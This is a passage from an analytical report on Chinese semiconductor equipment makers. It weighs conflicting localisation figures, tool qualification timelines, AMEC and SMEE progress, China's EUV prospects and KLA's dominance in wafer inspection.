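| Deposition | Over 40% | 20–30% | 27% |
| Metrology and inspection | 25% | Not given | 10% |
| Lithography | 18% | Under 5% | Among the lowest |

The association is the China Semiconductor Industry Association, which released its data in January 2026. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) took the overall figure from the newspaper Commercial Times, which had taken it from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News. TrendForce took the metrology and lithography figures from another outlet, Anue. The numbers then spread widely, with some errors. TrendForce reports that metrology's share had risen by about ten points since 2022 and lithography's by about six, while van Gerven (2026), in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, attributes the ten-point rise to lithography.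 So the many articles that give 35% are probably repeating one count.

They also disagree about what the 35% measures. Tom's Hardware calls it a share of Chinese fabs' purchases. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026), a DigiTimes article, calls it a share of the tools installed in the fabs, up from 25% a year earlier. That would be a remarkable rise for one year. If Chinese fabs enlarged their stock of tools by a fifth in 2025, about 85% of the new tools would have had to be Chinese.

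Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) attributes the figure to a Deloitte China white paper and gives the size of the Chinese equipment market as $55.9 billion. With 35% of that market, Chinese makers would have sold nearly $20 billion of equipment. Naura, AMEC and the cleaning-tool maker ACM Research together had revenue of about $10 billion at most. Piotech, another of the larger firms, took in only $617 million in the first nine months of the year, so it's hard to see who could have sold the rest.

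Lin and colleagues add up the revenue that the main Chinese toolmakers earned in China, about $11 billion in 2025, and compare it with $39.2 billion of imported equipment. The Chinese share of the combined total is about 22%. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a similar share of 23.2% for 2025. Both sources give 8% for 2021.

Different definitions could explain most of the gap between 21% and 35%. Lin and colleagues note that Chinese toolmakers usually book revenue about a year after an order, while foreign makers take one or two quarters. They expect Chinese makers to earn $15 billion in 2026, largely from orders placed in 2025. Counting those orders in place of 2025 revenue raises the Chinese share to about 28%. Some Chinese tools also cost about 20% less than foreign ones. If that discount applied to all Chinese tools, counting machines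 instead of money would raise the share to about 32%. The association may not have counted in either of these ways, but its figure and Bernstein's could both describe the same market.

Its figures for etch and deposition look high as a measure of spending, though. CSET's world shares allow a rough check. If Chinese fabs bought 41% of every type of tool in 2024, and Chinese makers sold only to them, then Chinese makers supplied about 27% of dry etch purchases and 17% of deposition purchases. In a second report that month, Lin and colleagues put Chinese makers' 2025 sales growth at 37% in dry etch and 67% in deposition, while the Chinese market as a whole grew about 11%. Those growth rates would bring the two shares to about 33% and 26%, close to Bernstein's own 31% and 27%. The two methods aren't fully independent, since both rely on what companies report.

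The lithography figures differ mainly because of what they include. According to Tom's Hardware, most of the 18% is in tools for older chips and for packaging, the stage that joins finished chips together. These machines cost far less than ASML's scanners, so their share is much larger by number than by value. The under-5% figure comes from Ijiwei, a Chinese industry information service, and is more consistent with CSET's finding that China's share of world sales is close to zero.

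The figures for mature nodes, the older generations of chip, are harder to reconcile. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers supply 50–60% of etch tools there and that their gains are concentrated in mature-node tools. Lin and colleagues believe that the gains before 2025 came mainly from advanced logic and flash memory, where fabs most urgently needed alternatives, and that mature logic began to catch up only in 2026. The two sources may define mature nodes differently, or one may be wrong. Nobody seems to publish the count by both process step and node that the question requires.

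### Which steps Chinese tools already do

A localisation rate combines hundreds of steps, from washing off resist to etching holes a hundred times as deep as they are wide. For some steps, Chinese tools already have the yield, throughput and uptime that volume production needs. Chinese industry figures told the newspaper Securities Times in May 2026 that the next three to five years would decide whether domestic tools could progress from working prototypes to machines that meet that standard, according to Tom's Hardware.

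Chinese tools are best established in the supporting steps. Tom's Hardware puts their share of resist stripping in China above 80%. TrendForce reports that Naura supplies more than 60% of the equipment on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, but the figure refers to oxidation and diffusion tools, so it presumably means 60% of the furnaces. Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, has ordered ACM Research's single-wafer cleaning tools for its 28-nanometre lines. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) reports that Naura's etchers for 28-nanometre chips are also in mass production. All of these tools are at least adequate, but they serve a generation of chips that leading fabs introduced around 2011.

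**Deep etch for flash memory.** Chinese makers have their strongest claim to a difficult step here. In its first-quarter report, *2025 年第一季度报告* (2025), AMEC states that its tools for etching holes with very high depth-to-width ratios in advanced memory have reached volume production. Lin and colleagues lend some support by attributing the rise in localisation in 2025 mainly to flash memory. YMTC, China's main flash maker, reportedly bought more than half of the equipment for its third factory in Wuhan from domestic suppliers. The chips it makes with these tools are good enough to sell, but this doesn't show whether the tools yield as many good wafers as Lam's would.

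In April 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill to tighten export controls after removing a proposed ban on cryogenic etch tools, which etch at very low temperatures. The ban would have affected Lam and Tokyo Electron. Its drafters presumably thought Chinese fabs would struggle to replace these machines, though legislators may not be good judges of that.

Flash makers use plasma-enhanced CVD, in which a plasma helps the gases react, to build the stack of films that the deep etch then cuts through. TrendForce reports that Piotech's share of the installed tools of this type on YMTC's flash lines rose from 15% to 30%. Even with few alternatives, YMTC would be unlikely to buy so many more of Piotech's tools if their films were too uneven to etch.

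**Metal films.** Naura has a tenth of the world PVD market, which shows that Chinese tools can coat wafers with metal in production. Filling a deep, narrow contact without leaving a void is harder, and fabs often use CVD or ALD for it. AMEC reported in early 2025 that it had put six film tools for advanced chips on the market and was still developing several tools for depositing metal films from vapour.

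Lin and colleagues list ALD tools among the products of both AMEC and Piotech, but Chinese makers had less than 1% of world ALD sales in 2024. Chinese fabs accounted for about two-fifths of world spending on equipment that year. If they bought a similar share of the world's ALD tools, Chinese makers supplied less than 3% of what those fabs bought. These shares could be higher in 2026, because products may have improved and toolmakers earn revenue well after a first trial.

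AMEC's range of film tools has expanded well ahead of its sales. By August 2026 it had 24 types of deposition, polishing and metrology tool, according to China Daily. TrendForce's *China’s Etching Tool Giant AMEC Flags Up to 35% Profit Growth* (2026) reports that AMEC told investors its film-tool sales had surged in 2025. Lin and colleagues put AMEC's share of Chinese makers' deposition sales at 3% in 2025, up from 1%, compared with 65% for Naura.

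In the gate-all-around transistors used in the newest processors, the gate that switches the transistor on and off surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. Fabs make these sheets by growing alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etching away the silicon-germanium without eating into the silicon. This selective etch is one of the hardest steps at the leading edge, and there is no good public evidence that a Chinese tool does it in production. AMEC is closer on the growth step. In early 2025 its epitaxy tools, which grow such crystal layers, were in trials on customers' production lines, and several makers of advanced logic chips had approved the process.

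*Challenges and opportunities for semiconductor equipment facing 15th Five-Year Plan* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), published in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin, still lists tools and components for advanced nodes among the industry's main bottlenecks. It mentions gate-all-around as a new technical path for China to explore. Ye, Zhu and their colleagues work for Chinese research institutes and equipment alliances that would benefit from more funding, but their view fits the sales data.

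| Step | Status of Chinese tools |
|---|---|
| Stripping, cleaning, furnaces | In production at 28 nanometres and older |
| Deep etch for flash | In volume production, according to AMEC |
| Plasma-enhanced CVD for flash | In production, with 30% of installed tools at YMTC |
| Metal PVD | In production, with 10% of world sales |
| Contact etch for advanced logic | In volume production, according to AMEC |
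| Epitaxy for advanced logic | In customer trials in 2025 |
| Metal CVD | Several tools in development in 2025 |
| ALD | On sale, with under 1% of world sales in 2024 |
| Selective etch for gate-all-around | No public evidence of production use |

### AMEC's tools at TSMC and SMIC

AMEC claims that TSMC's supply chain uses its etch technology for chips from 65 nanometres down to 5 and 3 nanometres. If so, AMEC has passed the tests of a demanding chipmaker that is free to buy elsewhere. TSMC has not publicly confirmed how much it uses AMEC's tools.

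The best evidence of how close Chinese tools have come is in reports that TSMC was removing them. TrendForce, citing a Nikkei report based on unnamed sources, says TSMC's earlier advanced lines included etchers from AMEC and tools from Mattson, but its 2-nanometre lines will have no Chinese equipment. PhoneArena's *TSMC might have given in to pressure from the U.S* adds that TSMC had also planned to remove Chinese tools from its 3-nanometre fabs, but dropped the idea because it would have caused too many complications. The sources had no obvious reason to overstate AMEC's progress. If they are right, TSMC was using AMEC's tools at 3 nanometres and preferred keeping them to the disruption of replacing them.

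TSMC's removal of Chinese tools is weak evidence about their quality. The Decoder's *TSMC is removing all Chinese equipment from its 2 nm chip factories* links it to a proposed US law, the Chip EQUIP Act, which would bar companies that receive federal funding from buying equipment from Chinese suppliers. TSMC is building a 2-nanometre fab in Arizona, and it would be convenient to use the same tools in every fab that makes these chips. AMEC did lose the chance to learn from TSMC just as TSMC moved to gate-all-around transistors. The removal also suggests that TSMC could equip a new generation without AMEC, which is unsurprising because the established makers offer tools for every step.

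A January 2026 report is hard to reconcile with this. Jiemian News, again cited by TrendForce, wrote that AMEC's 5-nanometre etcher had "successfully entered validation" on TSMC's advanced lines. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in volume in 2020 and was reducing its use of Chinese tools, so a trial starting around 2025 would be unexpected. Jiemian may have been describing a new model or an additional step, or repeating an old story, so the report is not good evidence of a new breakthrough.

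The following month, TrendForce also relayed a report from the Japanese outlet Newsswitch that AMEC was testing 14-nanometre equipment at SMIC. This is compatible with the claim that fabs already used AMEC's tools at 5 and 3 nanometres, because each chipmaker qualifies a tool for a particular step in its own process. TSMC could use AMEC's etcher for a less demanding step at 5 nanometres while SMIC tests a different AMEC tool for a harder step at 14. AMEC says SMIC has bought at least 800 of its tools, so the trial is unlikely to be SMIC's first experience with the company.

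"A 5-nanometre etcher" is therefore a vague description. A 5-nanometre process has many etch steps, and AMEC could truthfully use the phrase if its tool performed only one of them. The evidence from TSMC supports the claim that a newcomer can build a leading-edge tool for some steps, but not that AMEC could equip most of the etch steps in a leading-edge fab.

### Buyers with little choice

According to Lin and colleagues, Chinese fabs mostly kept domestic toolmakers as backups before October 2022. Helping a local supplier develop an advanced tool wasn't worth the trouble when a fab could buy a better one and start production sooner. US export controls made it worthwhile. Fabs that expected to lose access to foreign tools opened more of their processes to domestic makers, let them test early prototypes on production lines, and paid for more of the work of checking and improving the tools.

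Export controls have led Chinese fabs to buy domestic tools they would once have rejected. Those purchases have also improved the tools by letting their makers learn from production wafers. Market share reflects both effects, so it can't be used on its own to measure how much the tools have improved.

Export controls on tools don't fully explain the growth in Chinese makers' share. Lin and colleagues estimate that it rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2022, mostly before the October 2022 rules, although earlier American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC had already given fabs reason to worry. Over the next two years the share rose only to 16%, even though Chinese makers' revenue more than doubled, because fabs also bought more foreign tools, partly to stockpile them. Imports rose from about $22 billion to $38 billion.

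Chinese fabs that can still buy foreign tools often do. US rules still allow sales of most dry etch tools, and Lam's revenue in China rose 36% in 2025 while Tokyo Electron's fell 20% and Applied Materials' fell 12%. Lin and colleagues think Lam did better because most of the new demand came from advanced logic, where it has a larger share. Some fabs may also have been stockpiling. Even so, they spent much more on an American supplier that Washington could cut off at any time, although domestic etchers were cheaper. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese etchers do not yet match Lam's on the hardest logic steps.

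Between 2018 and 2024, Tokyo Electron's sales in China grew by 25% a year, compared with 15% for Lam and 12% for Applied Materials. Lin and colleagues infer that Chinese fabs cared more about avoiding American suppliers than about buying Chinese tools. A fab replacing an American tool would often have gone to another established maker first.

The Chinese government has since restricted chipmakers' choice of tools. TrendForce reports, from unnamed sources cited by Commercial Times, that by the end of 2025 the authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic makers. The government has not announced the rule, but chipmakers reportedly need to meet it to get approval to expand. The rule came too late to affect the gains up to 2024 that CSET measured, but from 2026 onwards any rise in the localisation rate will be partly due to it.

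The rule has a particularly strong effect on etch and deposition. If lithography takes a quarter of a new fab's equipment budget and all of it goes abroad, domestic makers have to supply two-thirds of everything else for the fab to spend half its budget at home. The fab will tend to buy the easiest tools from domestic makers first and keep its foreign purchases for the steps where a bad tool would do the most damage. Two fabs with the same localisation rate could therefore depend on foreign suppliers to very different degrees.

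Subsidy rules suggest that Chinese toolmakers have a larger share of the equipment used for older chips. Nexchip, a Chinese contract chipmaker, has said it can receive subsidies if domestic makers supply more than 50% of its equipment for nodes of 120 nanometres or older, or more than 25% for 40 and 28 nanometres. Lin and colleagues think the government set these thresholds slightly above what fabs were already buying. If they are right, the domestic share at 28 nanometres was under 25% when the rules were set, well below what the 60% figure for Naura's furnaces might suggest.

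### Falling margins

Chinese toolmakers can be assured of buyers and still not get good prices. AMEC's revenue grew 36.6% in 2025, but its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the tools, fell by 1.9 percentage points to 39.2%. Naura's fell by 2.8 points to 41.4% over the first nine months, and ACM Research's by 5.7 points to 44.4% over the year. *中微公司 2025年报点评* (Zhao, Ni and Wang, 2026), a securities analysts' note on AMEC's annual results, found that AMEC's profit excluding one-off items rose only 11.6%. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, but their margins mostly did not improve.

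Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, blames the falling margins on a price war among Chinese toolmakers over orders that used to go to foreign companies. AMEC and Naura had 47% and 48% of Chinese toolmakers' dry etch sales in 2025. They can only undercut each other like this if customers see their tools as near substitutes, so the falling margins are evidence that more than one Chinese company can now build an adequate etcher for the steps they compete on. Chinese fabs still buy from Lam for the hardest steps, so the margins are not evidence about those.

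Low profits may also come from the high cost of new products that customers are still testing. Piotech's revenue nearly doubled in the first nine months of 2025, but its net income for the first half fell 27% because of these costs. Its margins might recover once fabs accept the products, or each new tool might bring the same costs.

Low margins leave Chinese companies less to spend on R&D, which could slow them down on the steps they have yet to master. AMEC's R&D budget in 2025 was roughly $500 million, close to 30% of its $1.74 billion revenue. The fall in its gross margin cost it about $33 million, or 6% of that budget. State subsidies could more than make up the difference, since the government is reportedly preparing as much as 500 billion yuan for chip manufacturing.

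## How long a new toolmaker needs to qualify

Low prices help Chinese toolmakers win orders, but a fab still has to qualify a tool before using it in production. At a leading fab, qualifying a new etch or deposition tool can take as long as designing it did. Established makers avoid most of this process when they build more units of an existing design.

### From a test wafer to the tool of record

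Procedures differ between fabs, but most new tools go through similar stages.

| Stage | What the tool processes | What engineers check |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | A few dozen test wafers at the toolmaker's site | Speed, evenness, selectivity and the shape of the features |
| Evaluation tool | Test wafers in the customer's fab | Particles, stray metals and whether results repeat |
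| Pilot lots | A few lots of wafers with real circuits | Electrical behaviour and yield, compared with the existing tool |
| Volume trial | Thousands of product wafers over weeks or months | Drift, uptime, throughput and chamber matching |
| Tool of record | Normal production | The same measures, for as long as the tool runs |

The toolmaker often lends the fab an evaluation tool and gets paid only if the fab accepts it, so a small company has to finance a machine worth millions of dollars while it waits. According to Tom's Hardware, the fab checks reliability, particles, drift and throughput under sustained use, which is a much harder test than making one good wafer under controlled conditions.

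For a pilot lot, engineers typically split a carrier of 25 wafers. About half go through the new tool and the rest through the current one, and all other steps are the same for all 25. If the two groups end up with different yields, the new tool is the likely cause.

### Why each test of yield takes months

Small faults are hard to detect with split lots. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI chips, 70% of which work. Running 12 wafers through each tool gives 720 chips per tool, and chance alone would often produce a yield gap of two or three percentage points. A tool that ruins one chip in 200 lowers the yield by about a third of a point, and the fab would need to run roughly 2,300 wafers through each tool to tell that loss from chance. Inspection straight after the step finds many faults sooner, but mostly the kinds engineers already know to look for.

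A tool with four chambers and a five-minute step could treat 2,300 wafers in about two days. The fab then has to wait while the wafers go through the remaining process steps. At a day and a half per layer, an 80-layer wafer takes four months to finish. If the new tool's step comes early in the process, the fab waits for nearly all of that time.

Some of this time is spent in queues, which a fab can let a few urgent lots skip, but those lots still have to be processed. A lot that goes through 1,000 operations averaging an hour each, including the trips between tools, needs about six weeks even if it never waits. Chipmakers may also run finished chips for 1,000 hours under heat and raised voltage to see whether they wear out early, which takes about another six weeks.

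With ten evaluation tools, a toolmaker could try ten recipes at once and learn much more from each round, but the results would take just as many months to come back.

### Published estimates

Tom's Hardware reports that the industry standard for qualifying a new etch or deposition tool for production is 18 to 24 months after it is installed on a leading-edge line. If each full yield test takes four months, there is time for four to six tests in a row. Yin's estimate of two to three years of tuning is longer, perhaps because engineers continue to adjust a tool after it has qualified.

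Chinese fabs often validate domestic tools within about a year, more quickly than foreign ones, according to a Newsswitch report relayed by TrendForce in February 2026. Many of those tools are for older chips. A 28-nanometre chip has perhaps 40 layers, so its wafers finish in about half the time of leading-edge wafers, and engineers can fit in more rounds of testing. Chinese fabs also want these tools to succeed, so they may give them priority or accept slightly worse results. Qualification could therefore take a year at 28 nanometres and still take two years at the leading edge.

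A new toolmaker first has to develop the machine. AMEC told its shareholders in 2025 that developing a new tool used to take three to five years and now takes two or less. AMEC had two decades of experience and was working on more than 20 new tools, so a company building its first etcher would probably need longer.

### A newcomer's timeline

As a rough estimate, a toolmaker trying to win one step in a leading-edge process would need two years for development and three months to install and check the evaluation tool. The tool would then go through three rounds of pilot lots, each taking four months in the fab and one month for analysis and adjustment. The volume trial would run for two months, and its last wafers would take four more to finish. Once the fab approved the tool, the toolmaker would need six months to deliver production units.

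| Stage | Months, one after another | Months added, with overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Development and laboratory work | 24 | 18 |
| Installation and checks | 3 | 3 |
| Pilot lots | 15 | 5 |
| Volume trial | 6 | 6 |
| Delivery of production tools | 6 | 0 |
| First production wafers finish | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 36 |

If the stages run one after another, qualification takes 24 months from installation, the top of the range that Tom's Hardware gives. The first production chips then appear nearly five years after the project starts.

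In the overlapping version, the toolmaker ships its evaluation tool six months before finishing its laboratory work. The fab starts a new round of pilot lots every month and adjusts the recipe using measurements taken right after the step. Once the fab has the first round's yields, it begins the volume trial and orders production tools without waiting for the other two rounds. This cuts qualification to 14 months and the whole project to three years.

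Saving this time is risky. If the first round reveals a fault that the early measurements missed, the next two rounds probably have it too, and the fab may have ordered tools it cannot use. Even a machine that worked perfectly on arrival would need about nine months: three for installation and checks, two for the volume trial and four for its last wafers to finish.

The timeline covers one step at one fab and leaves out installing and matching the production tools. A toolmaker can pursue several steps at once, but each needs its own recipe and trial, and the fab's engineers have limited time for new suppliers.

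### What a fab risks by trying a new tool

On the state broadcaster CCTV on 17 May 2026, Chang and Yin jointly appealed for more trials. Tom's Hardware reads this as a coordinated message that Chinese fabs should qualify domestic tools before the United States cuts off more foreign supply. Chang's proposed first batch of up to 100 wafers would fill at most four carriers.

A fab can afford to risk 100 wafers on a trial. If a leading-edge wafer sells for $20,000, ruining all 100 would cost $2 million. If an established maker's tool costs $5 million and the newcomer's is 20% cheaper, the fab saves $1 million per tool. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month needs about two such tools for a five-minute step, so it would save about $2 million on that step, just enough to cover the lost wafers.

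Using the tool in production is a much bigger risk. Running 80% of the time, it would treat around 320,000 wafers a year, worth $6.4 billion when finished. If it ruined one chip in 200, the fab would lose $32 million a year to save $1 million once. Even for older chips that sell at $3,000 a wafer, the loss would be nearly $5 million a year. A lower price gives a fab very little reason to change tools unless it is almost certain that yield won't fall.

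A fab that cannot get an established tool has more reason to accept a newcomer's machine, because even one that ruins one chip in 20 still lets the fab make the other 19. Export controls have put some Chinese fabs in that position.

Tom's Hardware's *China's premier chipmaker SMIC faces chip yield woes* estimates that SMIC diverted $30 million to $75 million from its R&D budget in the first quarter of 2025 to debug new tools. SMIC spent $150 million on R&D that quarter, and the estimate is the difference between that and its usual 8% to 10% of revenue. Some of the shortfall may have had other causes, and the tools may not all have been Chinese.

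### AMEC and Piotech since their founding

On the timeline above, a capable newcomer could qualify its first step within about four years. AMEC and Piotech took much longer to reach a substantial market share. AMEC gained most of its dry etch market share at least 15 years after its founding, and Piotech, founded in 2010, gained most of its CVD share after about 13 years. Both companies must have had tools in production before their sales became visible in global figures, so these dates overstate how long it takes to qualify a first step.

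A toolmaker has to qualify its tools for each new step, with each customer, and often again when a customer moves to a new generation of chips. AMEC, then about 22 years old, was still reporting in its first-quarter results for 2026 that some of its high-end products were entering mass production, according to TrendForce's *China's AMEC Reportedly Produces Some of the Most Advanced Etching Tools* (2026).

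These histories also include years in which Chinese fabs could easily buy foreign tools and had little reason to help a local supplier. A newcomer that started today in China, or anywhere with a severe shortage of tools, might get its trials much sooner, but the wafers in those trials would take just as long to finish.

### China's immersion scanners

Scanners go through similar trials, which may not last much longer than an etcher's. Immersion scanners are the most capable kind of DUV machine, and they print finer features by putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* predicts that a fab would spend about a year learning to use a first Chinese model on engineering wafers, then about another year qualifying it for a single layer. Two years is the top of the range for an etch or deposition tool. The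 greater difference is how long it takes to develop a scanner that a fab would want to test.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002, announced an immersion scanner for 28-nanometre chips in 2023. In February 2026, TrendForce listed the company's 28-nanometre machines as in verification, but Tom's Hardware reported that summer that no fab had deployed the model.

SMEE has done better with dry scanners, which work without the water and print coarser features. The company says several have run for long periods at leading Chinese chipmakers and have processed more than 10 million wafers in total, with an operating rate above 92%, according to *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in the state-run Global Times. If SMEE counts each pass through a scanner as a wafer, a dozen machines running at 100 wafers an hour could reach that total in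 about a year. That would be real production experience, but on a small scale for a company more than 20 years old.

A second effort became public in July 2026. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023. Aishengna has absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the start-up whose scanner SMIC has been testing since September 2025. The Information had reported that the maker planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The companies involved have not confirmed these plans.

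Reports also differ on how far the machines have progressed. The Information's sources expected delivery in 2026, and Reuters' source said the scanner needed more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Tom's Hardware pointed out in September that there was still no indirect evidence, such as procurement records or early trial results, and that the reports gave no throughput figures.

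If five scanners did reach fabs in mid-2026, a two-year trial would end in mid-2028, after most or all of the 20 machines planned for 2027 had left the factory. Fabs would have to buy those machines before knowing whether they could use them. SMIC reportedly aims to use the Yuliangsheng scanner for 28-nanometre production in 2027, which could be as soon as about 16 months after its trial began. JP Morgan analysts quoted in The Straits Times cautioned that making a handful of machines does not show that the machines can hold their yield and alignment over thousands of wafer runs.

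Even if the Yuliangsheng scanner passes SMIC's trial, China may not be able to build many more. Stanciuc (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The trial results would then depend partly on lenses that the maker cannot reliably buy. If the maker later switched to a Chinese lens, SMIC would have to repeat much of the testing. Tom's Hardware reports that many other critical parts come from Japan, and that delays among Chinese suppliers limited output to about five machines in 2026.

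Huawei is coordinating the work and investing in the suppliers, according to the same Financial Times report. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the newspaper that a prototype achieves nothing on its own and that thousands of suppliers and customers have to move together. Huawei is well placed to help because it is also testing the scanner on its own production lines. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China develops domestic DUV lithography, but likelihood of EUV advance remains wafer-thin*, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said that ASML's real strength is its close work with suppliers and leading customers, whose feedback improves each generation.

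### From an EUV prototype to volume production

ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines to two research centres in 2006. Samsung and TSMC began making chips in volume with EUV 12 or 13 years later, in 2018 and 2019. Much of that time went into the light source. Early machines in the NXE:3400 series had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was too little for volume production, and ASML introduced 250-watt sources in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. Some of the delay also came from limited demand, because chipmakers could keep using multiple patterning.

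China's EUV prototype has not reached the point that ASML's had in 2006. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen laboratory had finished the machine early that year, and that it produced EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme. Reuters' sources thought 2030 was a more realistic date for working chips than the government's target of 2028. The prototype had still not made a working chip by October 2026, according to the Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*.

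News since August has added little to this. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in early October that China was developing EUV scanners but gave no date. The same month a start-up called Langdao Silex displayed a prototype light source without switching it on and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. ASML's commercial sources produce over 600 watts. If throughput depended only on power, a scanner that handles 220 wafers an hour with ASML's source would handle five or six with Langdao's. The true gap is probably wider, because Langdao seems to have measured its light at the plasma, while ASML measures what remains after a mirror has collected it.

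Francois-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at UBS, compares Chinese lithography as a whole with ASML's position in about 2004. If China moved at ASML's pace from there, it would reach volume production with EUV around 2040. Chinese engineers should be able to move faster, since they know that the method works and can learn from former ASML staff and parts from older ASML systems, but how much faster is a guess. The Tribune reports that several Korean experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years.

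Even the insiders' date of 2030 is for the first working chips. A fab would then have to qualify the scanner. If that takes two years, as Tom's Hardware expects for an immersion machine, production would start in 2032 at the earliest, and only on one layer.

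## Why KLA leads in inspection

A fab can judge a newcomer's etcher or scanner only with measurement tools it already trusts, most of which probably came from KLA. This challenges the view that only lithography tools are hard to copy. Inspection tools don't print or remove anything, and several large companies sell them, yet by one estimate KLA has almost three-quarters of the market. Its lead seems strongest in tools that search patterned wafers with light. Other companies lead in several kinds of electron-beam tool and in one kind that uses EUV light.

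### Searching a wafer with light

In an optical inspection tool, a lens forms an image of the wafer on a sensor while a stage moves the wafer underneath. KLA's most sensitive optical tools use a broadband plasma source, in which a laser heats gas in a bulb until it glows at wavelengths from the deep ultraviolet to the visible. Films and defects reflect each wavelength differently, so for each layer engineers have to pick the part of the spectrum where a defect stands out most from the surrounding pattern.

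Bright-field inspection tools collect the light that the wafer reflects straight back, and a defect shows up as a small change in brightness. Dark-field tools exclude that light and collect only what the surface scatters to the sides, so a smooth area looks black and a particle looks like a bright dot. Dark-field tools usually use a laser and scan faster, so fabs tend to use them for frequent checks and save bright-field tools for faint defects.

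Small defects scatter very little light. For a particle much smaller than the wavelength, the scattered light is proportional to the sixth power of the particle's diameter, so a 10-nanometre particle scatters 64 times less than a 20-nanometre one. Halving the wavelength makes the same particle scatter 16 times more. Toolmakers therefore want short wavelengths and very bright sources. Even then, the image is too blurred to show the shape of a 10-nanometre defect and shows only a change in brightness at that spot.

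A wafer carries many copies of the same chip, so the software looks for defects by comparing them. It checks each chip, or die, against its neighbours and marks the places where it differs from both. This die-to-die comparison needs no perfect reference image, but it misses any flaw that every copy shares. A large AI processor can fill a scanner's whole field, so a flaw on the reticle would appear in every chip on the wafer. Fabs therefore inspect reticles separately, or compare the wafer's image with the design.

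The two images have to line up to within a small fraction of a pixel, or every edge in the circuit will look like a defect. Harmless variation also makes real defects harder to detect, because a film slightly thicker on one side of the wafer reflects light differently there.

Finer pixels make small defects easier to find but slow the tool down. Suppose the sensor reads ten billion pixels a second and the tool scans a whole 300-millimetre wafer:

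| Pixel width | Pixels on the wafer | Scanning time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 nanometres | 7 trillion | 12 minutes |
| 50 nanometres | 28 trillion | 47 minutes |
| 25 nanometres | 113 trillion | 3 hours |

Each halving of the pixel width quadruples the scan time, and the extra pixels produce more false alarms. If harmless variation followed a bell curve, a scan with 50-nanometre pixels that flagged everything beyond six standard deviations would raise about 56,000 false alarms. At seven standard deviations it would raise about 70, but it would miss fainter defects. Real variation is more irregular than a bell curve, so much of the work of inspection is telling defects from harmless differences.

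### Searching with electrons

A scanning electron microscope sweeps a focused beam across the wafer and counts the electrons that come back from each point. It can show details a few nanometres wide. It can also find faults that light misses, such as a break beneath a metal contact, because the contact builds up a different electric charge and looks brighter or darker than its neighbours.

A single beam is slow because it visits one point at a time. A 300-millimetre wafer has about 707 trillion pixels if each is 10 nanometres wide. At 100 million pixels a second, one beam would need 82 days to scan the whole wafer.

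Sweeping the electron beam faster makes the image noisier. At 100 million pixels a second, the beam spends ten billionths of a second on each pixel, and a current of 10 nanoamps delivers about 620 electrons. Random variation in such a count is about its square root, or 4% here. At ten times the speed, each pixel would get 62 electrons and the count would vary by 13%, enough to hide a defect that changes the signal by 10%. A stronger current would help, but electrons repel one another, so packing more into the beam spreads it into a wider spot.

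Toolmakers therefore split the work among many beams. At the same speed per beam, 25 beams would scan the wafer in a little over three days, 100 beams in 20 hours and 1,000 beams in two hours. Each extra beam needs its own focus, and its detector must not pick up electrons from neighbouring beams. A fab can also scan only part of the wafer. With 25 beams, scanning 1% of it would take about 47 minutes, the same time the 50-nanometre optical scan above takes to cover the whole wafer.

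Fabs therefore combine optical and electron-beam tools. An optical tool scans wafers and lists the locations of possible defects, an electron microscope takes close-up pictures of some of them, and engineers work out which process step caused the fault. Metrology is a separate job. Han and colleagues explain that its optical tools measure films indirectly, by matching reflected light against simulated results.

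### How much of the market KLA has

Robert Castellano, who runs the market research firm The Information Network, independently estimates that KLA's share of metrology and inspection rose from 72.6% in 2024 to 73.8% in 2025 (*KLA Is Gaining Share as AI Chip Complexity Drives Up Yield Costs*, 2026). Applied Materials was second with 9.8%, down from 11.1%, and every other major competitor lost share. The whole market grew from $6.0 billion in 2020 to $12.9 billion in 2025.

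KLA's investor slides give it a lower market share, 58%, according to AllMind AI's *KLA Q3 FY2026 slides*. The two estimates probably define the market differently. Castellano's figures imply that KLA sold about $9.5 billion of these tools in 2025, which would be 58% of a market worth about $16 billion. KLA may be counting kinds of equipment that Castellano leaves out.

Neither figure shows KLA's share of each type of tool, but its accounts break down revenue by product line. OpenCapital, a financial data site, lists $1.5 billion for wafer inspection in the quarter to September 2025 and $667 million for "patterning", KLA's category for metrology and reticle inspection. Services brought in another $745 million. Wafer inspection therefore made up about 69% of combined wafer inspection and patterning sales.

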